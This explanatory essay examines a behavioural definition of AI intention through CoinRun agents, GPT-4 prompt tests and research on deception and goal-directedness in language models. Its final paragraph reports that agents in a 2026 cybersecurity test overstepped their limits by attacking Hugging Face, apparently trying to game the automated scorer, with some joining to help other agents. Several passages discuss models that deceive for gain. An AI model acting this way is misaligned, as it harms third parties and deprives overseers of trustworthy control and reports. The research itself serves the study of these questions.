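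The last theorem gives conditions under which the two definitions agree. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility however we alter the model. It must also break ties against its original policy, keeping it only if it is strictly better than the alternative. Without this tie-breaking rule, a bomber who didn't mind planting bombs might keep doing so after the insurer had guaranteed his money, and the test would miss his intention.

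Few real systems meet these conditions. Ward and colleagues recognise that a very broad range of systems can have intent under their behavioural definition, because any relevant change in policy counts, whatever the reason for it. They consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also appeal to Jonathan Richens and Everitt's result that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment.

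The behavioural version also describes the actual world rather than the world as the agent believes it to be. If the police have sold the bomber a fake bomb, his plan produces no payout, so an investigator has no payout to guarantee. Under the test, he then does not intend to collect the insurance, even with the repair for failed attempts.

Another problem is what counts as a change of policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, and a network that has stopped learning follows the same rule in every environment. Taken literally, the definition implies that such a network intends nothing, because its policy never changes. In their demonstrations, Ward and colleagues in effect treat each prompt or game level as a separate environment, and the system's behaviour in it as its policy.

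The model-free robot that learned to bomb aircraft by trial and error will still plant the bomb if the insurer guarantees the payout but the robot observes no difference. If its makers retrain it in a simulator where the payout is guaranteed, it will learn not to plant the bomb. Whether the robot passes the test therefore depends on whether we count training as part of the system that adapts.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) more readily attributes intention to such learners. It applies a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person acts with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe that the action might cause it, and act because of that belief. The definition does not explicitly require planning. A learner that is rewarded for a result could be said to want it, and training makes it more likely to choose actions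 that produce it. But the paper concedes that calling this "belief" may stretch the word, since a model-free learner has no model of what its actions do.

### Two agents in a video game

Ward and colleagues first apply their behavioural definition to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on this version learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when they put it elsewhere.

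When Ward and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it had not been running there to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

Before these tests, the two agents could have looked identical, because both run to the end of a standard level and pick up the coin. The example of the money and the deaths raised the same difficulty. An experiment can tell the two possibilities apart.

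But putting a coin in front of an agent does not quite guarantee that it gets the coin, because the agent still has to pick it up. A closer test would give the agent the coin at the start and see whether it went anywhere. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin is infeasible, so their result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

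### GPT-4, an ambulance and a banana

The other demonstrations used GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

In one prompt, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user was not allergic. The change is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

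In another, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it said that an apple was a good choice but kept hinting. According to the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

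Ward and colleagues added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the means as well as the end.

The method gave a stranger result when the user asked GPT-4 to translate some dangerous instructions from French into English. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the instructions described. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user something dangerous.

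Ward and colleagues give two readings of this. In the first, the definition is wrong about GPT-4 because they misjudged how GPT-4 modelled the situation. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named their purpose, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. In that case, it would have taught the user something dangerous unintentionally.

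On the other reading, GPT-4 knew all along what it was translating. Its training had given it the goals of being helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of something dangerous led it to give more weight to harmlessness. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

A further prompt, in which the user names the dangerous subject but says they know nothing about it, could help separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the guarantee. If GPT-4 also refused this prompt, the mention alone would explain the refusal, and the original change would be no evidence that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user.

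The ambulance prompt has the same weakness, because adding a sentence to a prompt only gives the model information that something has happened and does not fix that event from outside. A user who has called an ambulance may seem more likely to be having a real heart attack, and GPT-4 might recommend aspirin for that reason.

Ward and colleagues chose single exchanges with GPT-4 to illustrate the definition, not to test it statistically, and they do not report how often GPT-4 would have answered the same way. They also point out that a language model's answers can depend on small differences in wording, and that it can be hard to say when a change is meaningful.

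### Goals and deception in later models

Most later work on what language models intend concerns deception, which usually requires an intention to mislead. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose sorting research on deceptive AI into four levels of risk, using Ward and colleagues' account of intent. They apply this account to a system's design, so they don't have to find the intent behind each of its answers.

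Others have tried to measure intent from a model's answers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and measures the intention separately from the behaviour. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reports that models in the study had to work out whether one person could contact another through a chain of links. The researchers took a difference in error rates between complete and broken chains as a sign of a hidden preference. But a model might lean towards one answer without gaining anything from misleading anyone.

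One way to check is to remove any possible gain from misleading. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had models play games in which they sent a message to another player and could then act against what they had said. One version changed the order of turns so that the message could not affect the other player's decision. If a model misleads just as often in that version, it is probably not trying to influence the other player. Ward and colleagues' test is similar, but it guarantees the outcome instead of preventing the message from affecting it.

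Shkolnikov uses an even simpler example to show why misleading output is not enough to show intent. A program tosses one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to write that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it describes an illegal trade and a plan to hide it, but the program did not choose to mislead anyone.

Chance also affects a language model's output, since the model usually picks each word (or part of a word) at random, with odds that depend on the scores it gives to the possible continuations. Shkolnikov therefore looks at the scores as well as the words. A model that has traded on inside information keeps its gains by denying it, whereas a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the profit influences its answer.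 Checking the scores would also improve the GPT-4 demonstrations, where a change in a single answer could be due to chance.

In experiments with two families of models, Shkolnikov found that some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it suggested. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer. He argues that even this does not show that the deceptive goal originated in the model, since it could have come from the prompt or from training. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't require the goal to originate in the model. GPT-4 got its goal about bananas from its instructions, for example, and a hired bomber can intend an explosion that was someone else's idea.

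A system can also pass a test of intent by reflex. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a language model that had learned to drop a subject whenever a certain word appeared would behave as GPT-4 did after the user said "banana".

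Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in many closely related situations, varying what it has reason to believe. They warn that the results may still be hard to interpret. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. They think that, in the worst case, there may be no fact about what a current language model believes or wants that would settle the question. It could also be extremely difficult to tell a very capable deceiver from an honest system by its behaviour.

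Lack of ability causes the opposite problem, since a system may have a goal but be unable to pursue it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied this with an agent that had to reach a target square on a grid. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with goals that had intermediate steps, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it. Someone applying the behavioural definition could mistake such a distraction for evidence of intent.

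That study combined behavioural tests with an examination of the agent's internal activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also uses a grid and argues that outputs alone cannot show why an agent fails. In its experiments, altering the agent's written reasoning could strongly redirect the agent. An investigator might therefore compare the effect of guaranteeing an outcome in the agent's surroundings with the effect of writing into its reasoning that the outcome is guaranteed.

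None of this work requires a language model to have intentions in the way people do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that a system's behaviour can support describing it "as if" it had goals, but they treat whether such descriptions justify a stronger attribution of mental states as a separate question. Ward and colleagues' definition can be useful for "as-if" descriptions without settling that question.

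A real incident shows how difficult it can be to apply such a test. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were meant to be taking a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account, that its agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. To test METR's explanation, one would have to guarantee that the agents knew how the scorer worked, perhaps by giving them its code, and see whether they still attacked. The incident itself came close to testing OpenAI's account, because the agents attacked even though they had already found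 a way to generate the secret strings that served as answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. Knowing how it worked might not have stopped all of them, since some joined partly to help other agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied on records of the agents' messages and reasoning. It could not run new experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
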